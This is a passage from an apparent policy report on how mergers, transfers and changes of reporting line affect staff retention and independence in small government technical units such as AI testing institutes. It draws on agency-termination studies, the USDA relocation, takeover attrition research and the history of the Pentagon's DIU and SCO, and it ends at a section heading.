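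This finding fits AISI's recent history better than the one about parties. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office after Burnham replaced Starmer, and both belong to the Labour Party. A dataset that recorded only changes of party would miss this change of leader. A friendly government does not always protect an agency, either. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress.

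### When a merged agency counts as dead

Studies define the end of an agency differently, and the definitions differ most on the cases that matter for consolidation. In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve articles and concluded that the definitions were too different to combine the results. Researchers interested in political control tended to count more changes as endings than those interested in how organizations adapt.

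| Study | Agencies covered | Share ended | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Those in US departments in 1923, checked in 1973 | 15% | The boundary around the group disappears |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 59% | Abolition, or a new name, location and function together |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from the same data | 57% | Official listing as ended, with a new name, functions, staff and organization |
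| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 75% | Abolition, merger or split |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 58% | Abolition, merger, absorption or renaming |
| James and colleagues | 153 UK executive agencies, 1989–2012 | 71% | The end of its governing structure, but not a new name alone |

Whether the US National Archives survived depends on the rule used. In 1949 it became part of another agency and received a new name and new duties over federal records. Lewis counted the result as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues counted the archives as one of their 16 survivors because the leader, building and staff stayed the same.

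Greasley and Hanretty defend their broad definition by arguing that outsiders trust an agency for its name and record, and have to judge it afresh after a merger or a change of name. They recorded Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council as dead because a larger horticultural body took over its work in 2003, and they recorded the larger body as alive.

The same rules would give different results for the AI testing units. Lewis would not count AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office as an ending, because he excluded agencies that moved intact. He would not count CAISI's 2025 name change either, because the center stayed where it was. Under Greasley and Hanretty's reasoning, the name change would count as an ending, because it signaled to outsiders that the center's purpose had changed.

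Counting mergers as deaths also groups very different events together. In 1995 Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and got rid of its staff and most of its functions. In the same period the US Geological Survey absorbed the National Biological Service, along with most of its people and work. Lewis counts each as one death. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it eliminated four narcotics agencies. Lewis's 2004 article counts these as four terminations, even though federal drug enforcement was expanding.

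The choice can affect conclusions about causes as well as the number of deaths. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were more likely to survive when the government ran a large deficit, and argued that politicians short of money couldn't afford to close them. But governments with a surplus might create large agencies that absorb small ones. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies each year, the effect shrank, losing statistical significance in one of their three models and becoming borderline in the other two. Mergers may therefore explain part of the result.

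A better method is to estimate each outcome separately. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?* (Yesilkagit 2021) treats the three outcomes in its title as competing risks: an agency faces all of them at once, and the first to happen removes it from the others. Researchers can then test whether a feature that prevents abolition also prevents a merger. A statute could plausibly prevent abolition but not a merger if it required the work to continue and let a minister or president choose who did it.

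### What counting organizations leaves out

Like the studies of businesses, these studies measure only whether an organization still exists. Lewis said that the 2004 article measured how long agencies' structures last, not their functions, because almost all terminated agencies pass their functions to others. None of the main datasets follows individual experts after a merger or compares what an agency published before and after the merger.

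Carpenter and Lewis considered agencies that still exist in law after budget cuts have made them ineffective. They did not treat these as a separate category, arguing that such cases were rare and often ended in formal closure. That may be reasonable for a study of closures, but a testing unit could be more likely to lose capacity quietly than to be abolished.

The AI units also fall partly outside the populations studied. Lewis excluded research bodies and any office too small to be listed in the US government's official directory. Greasley and Hanretty excluded teams inside ministerial departments, which is where AISI has always been. The closest match in this respect is a dataset of changes inside Dutch ministries from 1980 to 2014. *Ministerial influence on the machinery of government*, by Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, uses it to test the effects of new ministers and of coalitions'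 ideology.

None of these datasets covers the American closures and mergers of 2025. A new dataset would be more useful if it recorded mergers separately and linked each reorganization to personnel records, so researchers could see which specialists left, when, and whether anyone with the same skills replaced them.

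## Studies of staff loss after reorganizations and takeovers

Congress's auditors have compiled something close to such a record for two research agencies at the US Department of Agriculture. In 2019 the department moved most of their jobs from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study food, farming and rural life. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants. Both agencies survived the move, so neither would appear in a count of closed agencies.

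### The move to Kansas City

Staff at the Economic Research Service (ERS) and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) learned in June 2019 where their agencies would move, and had about four months to decide whether to move or leave. The Government Accountability Office's *Agency Relocations* (2022) estimated that 121 permanent full-time staff left ERS during that fiscal year and 157 left NIFA, about 44% and 55% of the staff the agencies had when the year began. By July 2020 each had about 150 people, down from more than 300 in 2016, though some of that decline came before the move.

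Both agencies lost managers, and officials told GAO that too few remained to make hiring decisions, which made it harder to replace the other staff who left. NIFA lost seven of its eight budget staff and had to borrow five people from another agency, and one group of grants went out about two months late.

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020, but the number of its outlook reports held steady because the agency gave priority to them, as they are required by statute. A testing unit under the same pressure would probably keep producing whatever its minister or legislature had asked for and cut back on developing new methods, a loss outsiders are less likely to notice.

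Staff numbers recovered within three years. By June 2022 ERS had 285 permanent full-time staff and NIFA had 323, both more than before the move. ERS had 165 economists before the move, 131 just after it and 168 two years later. But experience did not recover as quickly. Before the move, 84% of ERS staff had worked there for more than two years. Two years after it, only 34% had, and at NIFA the figure was 21%. GAO counted reports but did not assess their quality, so its figures can't show whether the new economists' work was as good.

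The recovery also depended partly on relaxing the requirement that had driven people out. From November 2021 the department let some recruits work from anywhere, and NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022. The department had said it was moving partly to attract and retain highly qualified staff. It also expected to save more than $300 million over 15 years, according to an earlier GAO report.

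A comparison of ERS and NIFA suggests that fear of a new reporting line did not drive many of ERS's departures when the agencies moved to another city. In August 2018 the department had also planned to put ERS under its chief economist, who reports to the secretary's office, but it dropped this part of the plan before the move. NIFA never faced that change, yet it lost a larger share of its staff than ERS did. The department planned to move 77% of ERS's positions and 93% of NIFA's. As a share of the positions due to move, departures were nearly the same, at 48% for ERS and 53% for NIFA.

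The comparison suggests that most of the loss came from asking staff to relocate, though it covers only two agencies, and economists may find new jobs in Washington more or less easily than grant managers do. A testing unit that changes host but keeps its offices would probably lose fewer people than ERS did.

### Elections and repeated reforms

Experts can leave an agency for political reasons even when it isn't being reorganized. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis found in 2021 that senior US civil servants were more likely to leave after the presidency changed hands, particularly if their agency's outlook differed from the new president's. Some officials one rank down seemed to stay longer, perhaps hoping to be promoted into the vacancies. Elections are useful to researchers because, unlike most reorganizations, they happen on a fixed date whether or not an agency is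 in trouble.

A series of reorganizations may also do more damage than a single one. Researchers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, can study this with a database of changes to the formal structure of public bodies since 1980. Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017), in *More reforms, less innovation?*, gave each of 45 Flemish bodies a score for its history of mergers, absorptions, splits and similar changes:

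score = sum of (strength of the change ÷ years since it happened)²

Each body's reform score is based on the strength of its past changes, with 3 for a major change, 2 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one, and recent changes count for more. A major change two years before the survey adds 2.25 to the score, while one ten years before adds only 0.09. The researchers divided each score by the average for all the bodies and compared the result with chief executives' ratings of how typical innovation, risk taking, experimentation and creativity were of their organizations. Bodies with higher reform scores had less innovative cultures.

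The proposed explanation is that people who expect another reshuffle try not to displease the superiors who will decide their place in it, while managers make more decisions themselves and insist on the rules. If this is right, repeated consolidation threatens a testing unit's independence as well as its methods, because staff worried about their jobs will be slower to report unwelcome findings.

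The design has weaknesses. Only one executive answered for each organization, and organizations that had closed were not included. Politicians may also choose to restructure organizations that already lack new ideas. The researchers checked for boasting by marking down executives who claimed an innovative culture but made little use of techniques such as user surveys and quality standards, but this doesn't show whether the restructuring or the lack of ideas came first.

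*Structural reform histories and perceptions of organizational autonomy* (Kleizen, Verhoest and Wynen) applies a similar argument to independence. Governments often set up semi-autonomous bodies to give them discretion over strategy, but if ministers keep redesigning a body, its senior managers may come to feel that they have little discretion, whatever its legal status. *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen) uses a stronger design that follows organizations over time. A University of Antwerp summary of the group's research also lists higher absenteeism and less support for innovative work.

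The evidence on staff loss comes mostly from surveys of people's intentions to leave. Wynen, Boon and Verlinden (2022), in *Reform stress in the public sector?*, matched similar civil servants and linked exposure to many different kinds of change with intentions to leave and with presenteeism (working while ill). In the Australian Public Service's employee survey, the intention to leave was higher among people who identified strongly with their organization but were sceptical of the changes to it. This is worrying for a unit that recruits by appealing to its mission, because the staff who care most about the mission may be the first to object when a new host changes it.

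People who intend to leave may still stay, especially in public services with secure jobs and good pensions. Stress could also be a cause of reported change rather than a result. *Spiraling Out of Control?* (Verlinden, Wynen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether chronic stress affects how often civil servants believe their workplace is changing. If it does, surveys in which the same people report both change and stress will exaggerate the harm done by change. The Flemish scores avoid this problem because they come from official records.

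### Who leaves after a takeover

Studies of company takeovers have much larger samples, and the employees resemble AI testers more closely than most civil servants do. *Predictable Exodus* (Kim, 2019) used US Census Bureau records to follow about 230,000 employees of 3,700 young technology companies that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. It compared them with regular hires of similar age, earnings and gender who joined the same buyers in the same year. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. (Somers's MIT article about the study, *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, gives 33%.) The gap later narrowed because the acquired employees who fitted in badly had already left.

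Kim's explanation is that acquired employees didn't choose their new employer. Founders and investors negotiate the sale, and most of the staff hear about it afterward. To test this, Kim looked at where people went when they quit each company before the takeover. Some companies mostly lost people to other young firms, which suggests their staff preferred working at such firms. In the quarter of companies where this preference was strongest, acquired employees were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave within three years than in the quarter where it was weakest. The preference made no difference when the buyer's own staff shared it at least as strongly.

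Before moving a testing unit into a large department, a government could make the same check by looking at where the unit's former staff went. The department will probably struggle to keep the remaining staff if most of those who left joined AI companies and research groups, but the risk is lower if most moved to other departments.

Yahoo's 2005 purchase of Dialpad, an internet-calling company, is an example of a bad fit. Yahoo bought the company largely for the skills of its 40 employees, almost all of whom joined Yahoo. More than 70% left within three years, despite financial incentives to stay. Those who left objected to a bureaucracy that put procedure and coordination ahead of speed. Yahoo eventually closed the business.

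The employees a buyer most wants to keep are often the most likely to leave. Kim found that acquired employees in the top quarter of earners were especially prone to leave, but only from the second year, possibly because they were waiting for stock options to mature. Kim's data didn't show what jobs people did. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to compare jobs, and found that the gap between acquired and hired employees was larger for people with senior jobs or advanced degrees. Departures were highest in critical executive, technical, business development and sales roles.

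Some takeovers keep most of the acquired staff. Kim cites a hand-collected sample of roughly 100 deals in which the buyer mainly wanted the team and usually dropped its product. About 90% of the engineers in these deals stayed for at least a year. These buyers chose people they had work for and could reward them for staying. A department that inherits a testing unit may be unable to do the same.

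Kim's figures leave out founders and the roughly 10% of employees who never properly joined the buyer. They also don't separate resignations from dismissals, although acquired employees and new hires who left were about equally likely to end up unemployed. For a government, the larger problem is that Kim compares acquired employees with new hires. That comparison is useful to a company deciding how to recruit, but a government deciding whether to move a unit needs to know how many of the same people would have left without the move.

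### How departures remove a specialty

Departure rates understate the danger to a small unit. Suppose that ten experts cover five specialties, such as virology or network intrusion, and that two people know each one. If each person has a chance p of leaving during the year, and they decide independently, the chance that both experts in a given specialty leave is p². The chance that the unit loses at least one whole specialty is then:

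1 − (1 − p²)⁵

If 12% of staff leave, Kim's rate for ordinary hires, the chance of losing a specialty is about 7%. If 34% leave, the rate for acquired employees, the chance is about 46% (44% if the rate is 33%). A departure rate nearly three times as high therefore makes losing a specialty more than six times as likely.

| Departures in the year | Two experts per specialty | Two experts who tend to leave together | Three experts per specialty |
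|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7% | 21% | 1% |
| 34% | 46% | 64% | 18% |
| 50% | 76% | 86% | 49% |

The 50% row is close to the combined loss at ERS and NIFA in the year they moved. When one person leaves, close colleagues often follow, so it is optimistic to assume that people decide independently. The third column instead assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the decisions of the two experts in each specialty, which makes the chance that both leave p² + 0.3p(1 − p).

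The last column supports one of the arguments for consolidation. If a merger adds a third expert to every specialty, departures can rise from 12% to about 24% before the merged unit is more likely to lose a specialty than the old unit was. If a transfer adds no experts, every extra departure it causes raises the risk.

### Those who stay

Takeovers can also make the remaining experts less productive. *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) studied the patent applications of 3,933 inventors whose pharmaceutical companies had been bought. Output fell most among inventors who had lost the most status and centrality in the combined company. This suggests a risk for a testing unit's senior scientists, who may go from briefing ministers and choosing the tests in a unit of 30 to working several ranks below anyone who does either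 in a department of thousands.

*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) compares pharmaceutical inventors at acquired companies with inventors elsewhere. Acquisition raised the share who moved to another company by 12 to 19 percentage points and the share who stopped patenting by 8 to 17 points. The most productive inventors were more likely to go, so buyers weren't just keeping the best people and shedding the rest. Inventors who moved to another laboratory later produced about 30% fewer patents than similar inventors whose companies had not merged. Experts who leave a testing unit may therefore take some time to become as useful elsewhere, even if they stay in the field.

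Verginer and Riccaboni (2025), in *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity*, followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions. After a takeover, turnover rose by 13.5% and patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited the work, fell by 35%. Output fell most among inventors who stayed, especially those whose expertise closely matched the acquired company's field. Experienced inventors whose skills complemented the buyer's research maintained or improved their output.

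Verginer and Riccaboni count an inventor as having left when no new patent application with the company names that person, so someone promoted to run a laboratory could be miscounted as a departure. Companies also don't choose their targets at random, and a laboratory that has already had its best ideas may be more willing to sell. Ornaghi and Cassi partly addressed this by matching inventors on their earlier patents, and their results held when they controlled for the companies' finances. But patent records can't reveal whether a scientist was already bored or about to run out of ideas.

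### Coordination and autonomy

A buyer has to connect an acquired team to the rest of the company to use its work, but doing so can disrupt that work. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for Innovation*, call this the coordination-autonomy dilemma. They studied small technology firms bought by larger ones and found that firms that had not yet launched a product took longer to launch one if the buyer merged them into its own structure. Integration also slowed new products at all the acquired firms immediately after the purchase. These effects disappeared once the firms' technology was further along.

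By analogy, a host could safely take over a testing unit's settled work, such as running established question sets, sooner than its work on new methods. But models change every few months, so much of the unit's work never becomes settled, and the penalty for integrating it could last longer than it did for firms with a finished product.

Other ways of coordinating may be less disruptive. *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2009) found that buyers integrate teams when their work is interdependent, but have less need to when the teams already share common ground. People who know each other's methods and vocabulary can coordinate without a common boss. CAISI's interagency taskforce, TRAINS, could build such common ground between testers and weapons experts.

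Keeping a team separate also seems to help retain its staff. In *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the later published version of the research, Kim found that the gap in departures between acquired and ordinary employees was smaller when the buyer left the acquired company as a distinct unit, when the founders stayed, and among employees who had been at the company longer. But *Target Startup's Organizational Structure and Acquirer's Integration-Separation Decision* reports that buyers are more likely to keep a company separate when it has a complex internal structure, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the kind of company rather than the separation. A testing unit with a few dozen staff has a simple structure, the kind that buyers more often absorb.

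Keeping an acquired team too separate can hurt its output. Ornaghi and Cassi found that, among inventors who stayed, output fell mainly for those who did not work with the buyer's scientists and very little for those who did. The buyer's scientists may have picked the most promising partners, which would make collaboration look better than it is. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a team can keep its own leader, budget and tools while its members work on joint projects with people outside it. For a testing unit, that would mean working alongside the host's intelligence analysts without giving them control over its findings.

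### From companies to government testers

The first-year gap between 34% and 12% is probably too large to apply to a transfer between departments, because Kim's comparison group had just chosen to join the employer. The inventor studies' estimates are closer to what a government needs, because they compare people who went through a takeover with similar people who did not. Adding Ornaghi and Cassi's 12 to 19 percentage points to an ordinary departure rate of 12% gives 24% to 31%. If all those departures came within a year, the illustrative unit with two experts per specialty would have a 26% to 40% chance of losing both experts in at least one specialty.

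Government transfers may disrupt staff less than takeovers in some ways. Civil servants who move between departments usually keep the same ultimate employer, and often their pay and pension rights. The receiving department seldom has a team already doing the same work, which would make them redundant. The experts also joined knowing that ministers could reorganize departments.

Far higher pay at AI companies gives government testers a reason to leave. Those who stay often do so for the mission, their colleagues and access to unreleased models, and a move to a new department can damage all three. The department usually can't offer stock that vests over a few years, which companies use to persuade engineers to stay after an acquisition. The technology companies that best retained acquired staff offered such incentives, so their results are a poor guide to what a department could achieve.

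Fixed-term contracts make the timing of departures harder to interpret. Suppose a unit has 20 experts on four-year terms, with five terms ending each year. If four of those five experts normally renew, the unit loses one. If only two renew after a transfer, it loses three, although nobody has resigned. Some experts will wait for their term to end instead of leaving early, so the first year's departures could make a damaging transfer look harmless. A unit that hired most of its experts in its first year has a larger problem, because most of their terms will end together. If the host decides whom to renew, a low renewal rate may reflect the host's choices more than the experts'.

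## The Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office

Two small technical offices in the US Defense Department have changed bosses often enough to provide a rough test of how much the reporting line matters. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys commercial technology for the armed forces. The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) finds new uses for the forces' existing weapons and systems. Ash Carter created both, SCO in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense and DIU in 2015 as secretary. Neither has closed, and since January 2026 the same under secretary has supervised both.

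### DIU's changes of reporting line

Carter opened DIU in Silicon Valley, mainly to introduce the Pentagon to technology companies that had never sold to it. About a year later, in May 2016, he relaunched the unit to buy prototypes, put it directly under the secretary's office and brought in Raj Shah, a technology entrepreneur, to run it.

In 2018 the Defense Department had DIU report to its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael Brown, a former chief executive of the software company Symantec, ran the unit for four years and left in 2022, complaining that the Pentagon's leaders had neglected it. DIU's own funding that year was about $52 million, according to figures in GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025).

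The director went back to reporting to the secretary in 2023, when Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, took over. A law signed that December made the director a principal staff assistant, one of the senior officials who answer directly to the secretary. It also assigned DIU to coordinate the department's other work on commercial technology. Beck resigned in August 2025. *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* (Albon, 2025) reported that the circumstances were unclear and that a DIU spokesperson declined to comment.

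In the same month, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took control of DIU, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formalized the arrangement in January 2026 with a memo, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Michael now supervises DIU's strategy, planning and budget. But Hegseth could not remove the DIU director's legal right to go directly to the secretary, because only Congress can change it.

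Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader and Marine, became DIU director in March 2026. In October he took a leave of absence to help set up a new military command for drones and other autonomous weapons, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. A source told Vincent (2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*) that Metz reports directly to Hegseth. West was still leading work on the new command at the start of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

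| Period | Director answers to | Director and time in post | Yearly research and development funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Secretary | Raj Shah, under two years | "Very little", according to West |
| 2018–2023 | Under secretary | Michael Brown, four years | $87 million in 2022, $185 million in 2023 |
| 2023–August 2025 | Secretary | Doug Beck, just over two years | $983 million in 2024 |
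| Since August 2025 | Secretary by law, with the under secretary supervising | Owen West, seven months before going on leave, then Travis Metz | About $1 billion |

The dollar figures for 2022 to 2024 are for fiscal years and include two smaller bodies that DIU absorbed.

### What direct access brought

In their book *Unit X* (2024), Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped lead the relaunched unit, credit much of its early progress to Carter's personal backing. They saw that backing firsthand, but founders tend to credit direct access, and neither of them ran the unit without that access. Even in their account, Carter's support did not stop congressional appropriators from trying to cut off the unit's funding. Shah had a direct line to the secretary and Brown did not, but both had "very little budget", as West observed in DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’*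 (2026).

The budget jumped from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024, after the director returned to reporting to the secretary. But $589 million of the 2024 budget was a new item for getting products to the troops, which Congress added to the department's request. Without that item, funding grew by 113% in 2024. It had grown at the same rate in 2023, under a budget Congress passed while the director still reported to the under secretary.

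Congress also passed the law that has the director report directly to the secretary. Legislators who wanted DIU to do more probably gave it both the money and the higher rank, so the rank probably explains little of the funding. Directors with direct access did not stay longer, either. Brown, the longest-serving director, reported to the under secretary throughout his four years.

Direct access probably helped more with influence inside the Pentagon. After 2023 DIU had a seat on the department's main committees for management, budgets and military requirements. It also chaired the working group for Replicator, a program to get new weapons to the forces within 24 months. In January 2026 Hegseth abolished that group and the steering group above it, and replaced both with one that Michael chairs. DIU's director kept the legal right to see the secretary but lost a committee through which DIU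 had led work across the department.

The value of the remaining right depends on who is secretary. Breaking Defense traced both units' direct lines to Carter's personal sponsorship, and judged that Hegseth and the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, would be unlikely to welcome an attempt to bypass Michael. The head of a testing unit who may brief a minister would face the same problem if the minister had chosen the supervisor the head was trying to bypass.

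Hegseth had made DIU a "field activity", a standing organization that supplies a service to several branches of the military, and West told DefenseScoop that this gave it "permanence". Soon afterward, in July 2026, West cut DIU's seven technology teams to three, covering drones and autonomous warfare, networks that link sensors to weapons, and technologies that promise very large improvements in price, speed or capability. AI lost its own team, though officials told DefenseScoop that it would become part of everything the unit did (*DIU reshaping its tech priorities and portfolio teams under new leadership*). DIU now has more money and a firmer legal position than it had under Carter, but neither stopped a new director from changing what its specialists worked on.

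### When DIU was the host

DIU has also absorbed other units. To reduce duplication, it announced in August 2023 that it would bring in the National Security Innovation Network, which connected universities and start-ups with the military and had operated separately until that July. DIU centralized the network's finance, personnel and contracting work, and the network's own budget line fell 72%, from $77 million in fiscal year 2023 to about $22 million in 2024.

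Some of the network's work may have continued under DIU's own budget line, which more than tripled in the same year. The figures still illustrate why a host's total budget is a poor guide to what happens to a unit inside it. GAO also found that in September 2024, seven months after the merger was due to be complete, DIU had not confirmed that the network's goals matched its own.

### A buying method that outlived its structure

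DIU's most lasting product may be a way of writing contracts. It introduced the commercial solutions opening in 2016, after companies had complained for years that selling to the Pentagon was too slow and demanded too much paperwork. The method works as follows:

1. DIU and a military customer agree on a problem and describe it broadly, without specifying the product they want.
2. Companies have about ten days to send in a brief proposal, which usually runs to five pages at most, or 15 slides.
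3. DIU invites the most promising companies to pitch, asks the best of those for full proposals and negotiates an agreement. It aims to finish within 60 to 90 days.
4. The company builds and tests a prototype over the next 12 to 24 months.
5. If the prototype works, the customer can order production without holding another competition, because the companies already competed for the prototype.

The method uses a type of agreement called an other transaction, which is generally exempt from federal procurement regulations. The method also lets the buyer learn from the offers. When DIU asked for ways to link government and commercial satellite networks, it received 132 proposals and could initially afford eight agreements. It later added another when new needs came up.

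In March 2025, almost nine years after DIU introduced the method, Hegseth made it the default way to buy software. Control of DIU had changed twice by then, in 2018 and 2023. *Prepared Remarks by Owen West* (West, 2026) describes the policy to Congress, along with a growing program that places buyers from the rest of the department with DIU to learn the process.

The method could spread because it was a set of written steps and DIU was not the only office with the legal authority to use it. Other offices could copy it without taking over DIU or hiring its staff, and they had reason to because it saved them work. DIU has passed on products in the same way, handing its list of approved drones, the Blue UAS list, to the Defense Contract Management Agency, a larger organization that could run it at scale.

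But officials and companies told GAO that much of the method's value came from DIU's people, who typically knew both the military and the technology industry. One project used commercial data and machine learning to detect interference with satellite navigation. The military customer said it would have struggled to choose a company without DIU's help because the industry was changing so fast. An order from the secretary that makes every buyer use the same steps can't give them that knowledge.

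Similarly, another agency could take over a testing unit's software, question sets and test plan templates, but it would probably have more difficulty replacing the people who can tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the test was badly set up.

### Why DIU's record is hard to judge

Between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, DIU awarded 450 prototype agreements, worth about $1.7 billion. It reported that 62 of them had led to production contracts. That is a success rate of 14%, but the total includes many agreements that were still under way. DIU's own figure is 51%, which counts projects rather than agreements and leaves out projects that had not yet completed a prototype. A project can have several prototypes competing to solve one problem, so it can succeed even if most of them don't lead to production contracts.

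GAO's main criticism was that DIU could not adequately assess its own performance. Three of the five performance goals DIU set for the years after its 2016 relaunch had no consistent target. For example, DIU counted how many products reached the troops, but it had a target for that number only in some years. It did set a target for speed but usually missed it. GAO found that 85% of awards took longer than 90 days and that the average was about 172 days. Officials kept the target but described it as an ideal they did not expect to reach soon.

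When DIU took on a larger mission in 2023, it planned to have measurable goals by February 2024, but it still had none that September. The new mission was to meet the military's most critical needs at scale, and progress on that is harder to measure than the number of days it takes to sign a contract. William Russell, the GAO director responsible for the report, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could prototype and deliver commercial technology quickly. He was concerned about whether it could tell if the larger effort was working. DIU agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, and in May 2025 it said it was setting up a working group on metrics. More than a year later, West was still promising public "scorecards".

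Because of these gaps, neither supporters nor critics of direct access can show whether DIU delivered more when its director answered to the secretary. GAO's totals combine the years from 2016 to 2023, and even yearly figures would be hard to interpret because a product can take years to reach production. For example, the Navy tested two small undersea drones that DIU had helped it buy. Both prototypes were complete in 2019, and the Navy signed a production contract for one of them in 2023, when DIU had a different director.

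The best evidence that DIU was useful is that the military services and other partners provided more than 90% of the money for its prototypes when they could have spent it elsewhere. This shows demand for DIU's help, but not that the products made much difference to the forces using them.

Poor measurement also matters when a unit comes under a new supervisor. Hegseth ordered Michael to review DIU, SCO and four other organizations every year, so that each one "earns its place". A unit that has not established its own measures of success will find it harder to object to the ones its supervisor chooses. A testing unit's supervisor might choose the number of models tested, which would reward quick tests.

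### The case against standing outside the chain

Many people in the Pentagon think separate innovation units are part of the problem. A unit outside the normal chain can buy a prototype, but it doesn't run the program office that would have to order thousands of them, train people to use them and pay for repairs. If that office has no money set aside, the prototype goes no further. DIU officials told GAO that this sometimes happened even when a prototype worked. In 2023 DIU acknowledged that its earlier work had a limited effect, partly because it was not well placed to solve the department's problems with buying at scale.

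Hegseth used this argument to justify consolidation. The January 2026 memo describes the existing innovation offices as "workarounds built to bypass now-obsolete systems" and says they competed for the same mission. The Cipher Brief called the six main ones "previously-warring fiefdoms". GAO also found some evidence of poor coordination. The department had more than 100 innovation organizations, and an earlier attempt by several of them to work together had collapsed, partly because nobody was clearly in charge.

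GAO's case studies suggest that an early commitment from the eventual customer can matter a great deal. US Cyber Command agreed at the start of one project to fund the prototypes and the work that followed, and three of the four prototypes went into production. GAO studied only six projects and did not choose them to be representative, so this is more an illustration than a test. Still, DIU drew the same lesson and began looking for a buyer earlier. It has also placed staff in six of the combatant commands, which run military operations.

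Access to the secretary doesn't create a customer, as the critics say, but that doesn't mean DIU needed a new supervisor. It could build ties to the services while reporting to the secretary, and it was already doing so before 2025. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, recommended giving DIU a bigger budget and more infrastructure (Albon, 2025, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*).

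Some experienced officials also doubted that the new structure would be simpler. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told Breaking Defense that it blurred the lines between the under secretary and the units. He wondered which office a company with a good idea should now approach, and predicted friction.

### The Strategic Capabilities Office

SCO faced a more direct threat of absorption. In 2019 Michael Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, wanted to move it into the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The case for combining them was that both try to surprise adversaries. But DARPA mostly demonstrates technologies that nobody has yet, while SCO combines existing weapons and tactics in new ways and works quickly for commanders. Inside DARPA, SCO's short projects would have had to compete with long-term research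 for money and attention. SCO's director, Chris Shank, left in June 2019 during the dispute.

Congress intervened in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, giving SCO a statutory relationship with the deputy secretary, and SCO stayed out of DARPA. The argument that its work was different also seems to have lasted, because Hegseth's memo six years later describes SCO as "not a laboratory or policy office".

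In January 2025, two weeks before the Biden administration ended, the department also made SCO's director a principal staff assistant, the rank DIU's director already held. That promotion rested only on an official's decision, and Hegseth canceled it a year later in the same memo that put both units under Michael's supervision. DIU's director kept the rank, and SCO's director kept the legal relationship with the deputy secretary, because both came from statute.

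This is a better comparison than most because the same secretary dealt with both units on the same day, but Hegseth was relying on DIU for a drone program and may have had less reason to demote its director. The statutes protected only the reporting lines. Hegseth still gave Michael oversight of both budgets and ordered both units to use term-limited appointments as widely as the law allowed, including for technical posts. If a testing unit's host did the same, more of the unit's experts would need a renewal or a new job every few years.

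SCO's work is classified, so outsiders know even less about it than about DIU. They can see that it kept its name and its place in the law, but not whether its best engineers stayed after 2019 or whether its director still brings the deputy secretary ideas that the under secretary dislikes.

### Buying technology and judging it

DIU succeeds when others in the department want what it has bought, so it has good reason to stay close to its customers, let them pay for most of the work and follow the secretary's priorities. A testing unit that did the same would have a conflict of interest. If the tested companies or the officials promoting their products paid more than 90% of its testing costs, few people would trust a favorable result.

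Direct access to the secretary or minister also works differently for testers. A buyer uses it to overcome resistance, for instance when a service won't set aside money for production, while a tester needs it to deliver bad news before a model goes on sale. That access also gives the secretary or minister an easy way to ask for a milder report, and an official who is pushing for rapid adoption of AI has a motive to do so. Hegseth's close interest in drones brought DIU attention and a clear task, but equally close interest in the result of a safety test could lead to pressure to soften it.

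Less failure is also acceptable in testing than in DIU's work. DIU's officials considered it reasonable for about half of their projects to lead to production, because the prototypes that fail cost little compared with the ones that succeed. A testing unit that missed half of the dangerous capabilities it was looking for would give false reassurance. DIU's failures are also easier to find afterward, since each leaves behind a prototype that never went into production. If an official quietly drops an unwelcome finding about a model, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

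## The Pentagon's AI office and its test offices

The Pentagon also employs people to evaluate technology, which is closer to AI testing than the Defense Innovation Unit's buying is. Some of them tested AI inside the department's central AI office, which has changed its structure, its boss and its name since 2018. Others work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat. In 2025 the defense secretary cut most of the weapons testers' posts, although they, unlike the AI testers, had a statute of their own.

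### From joint center to Super Intelligence Office

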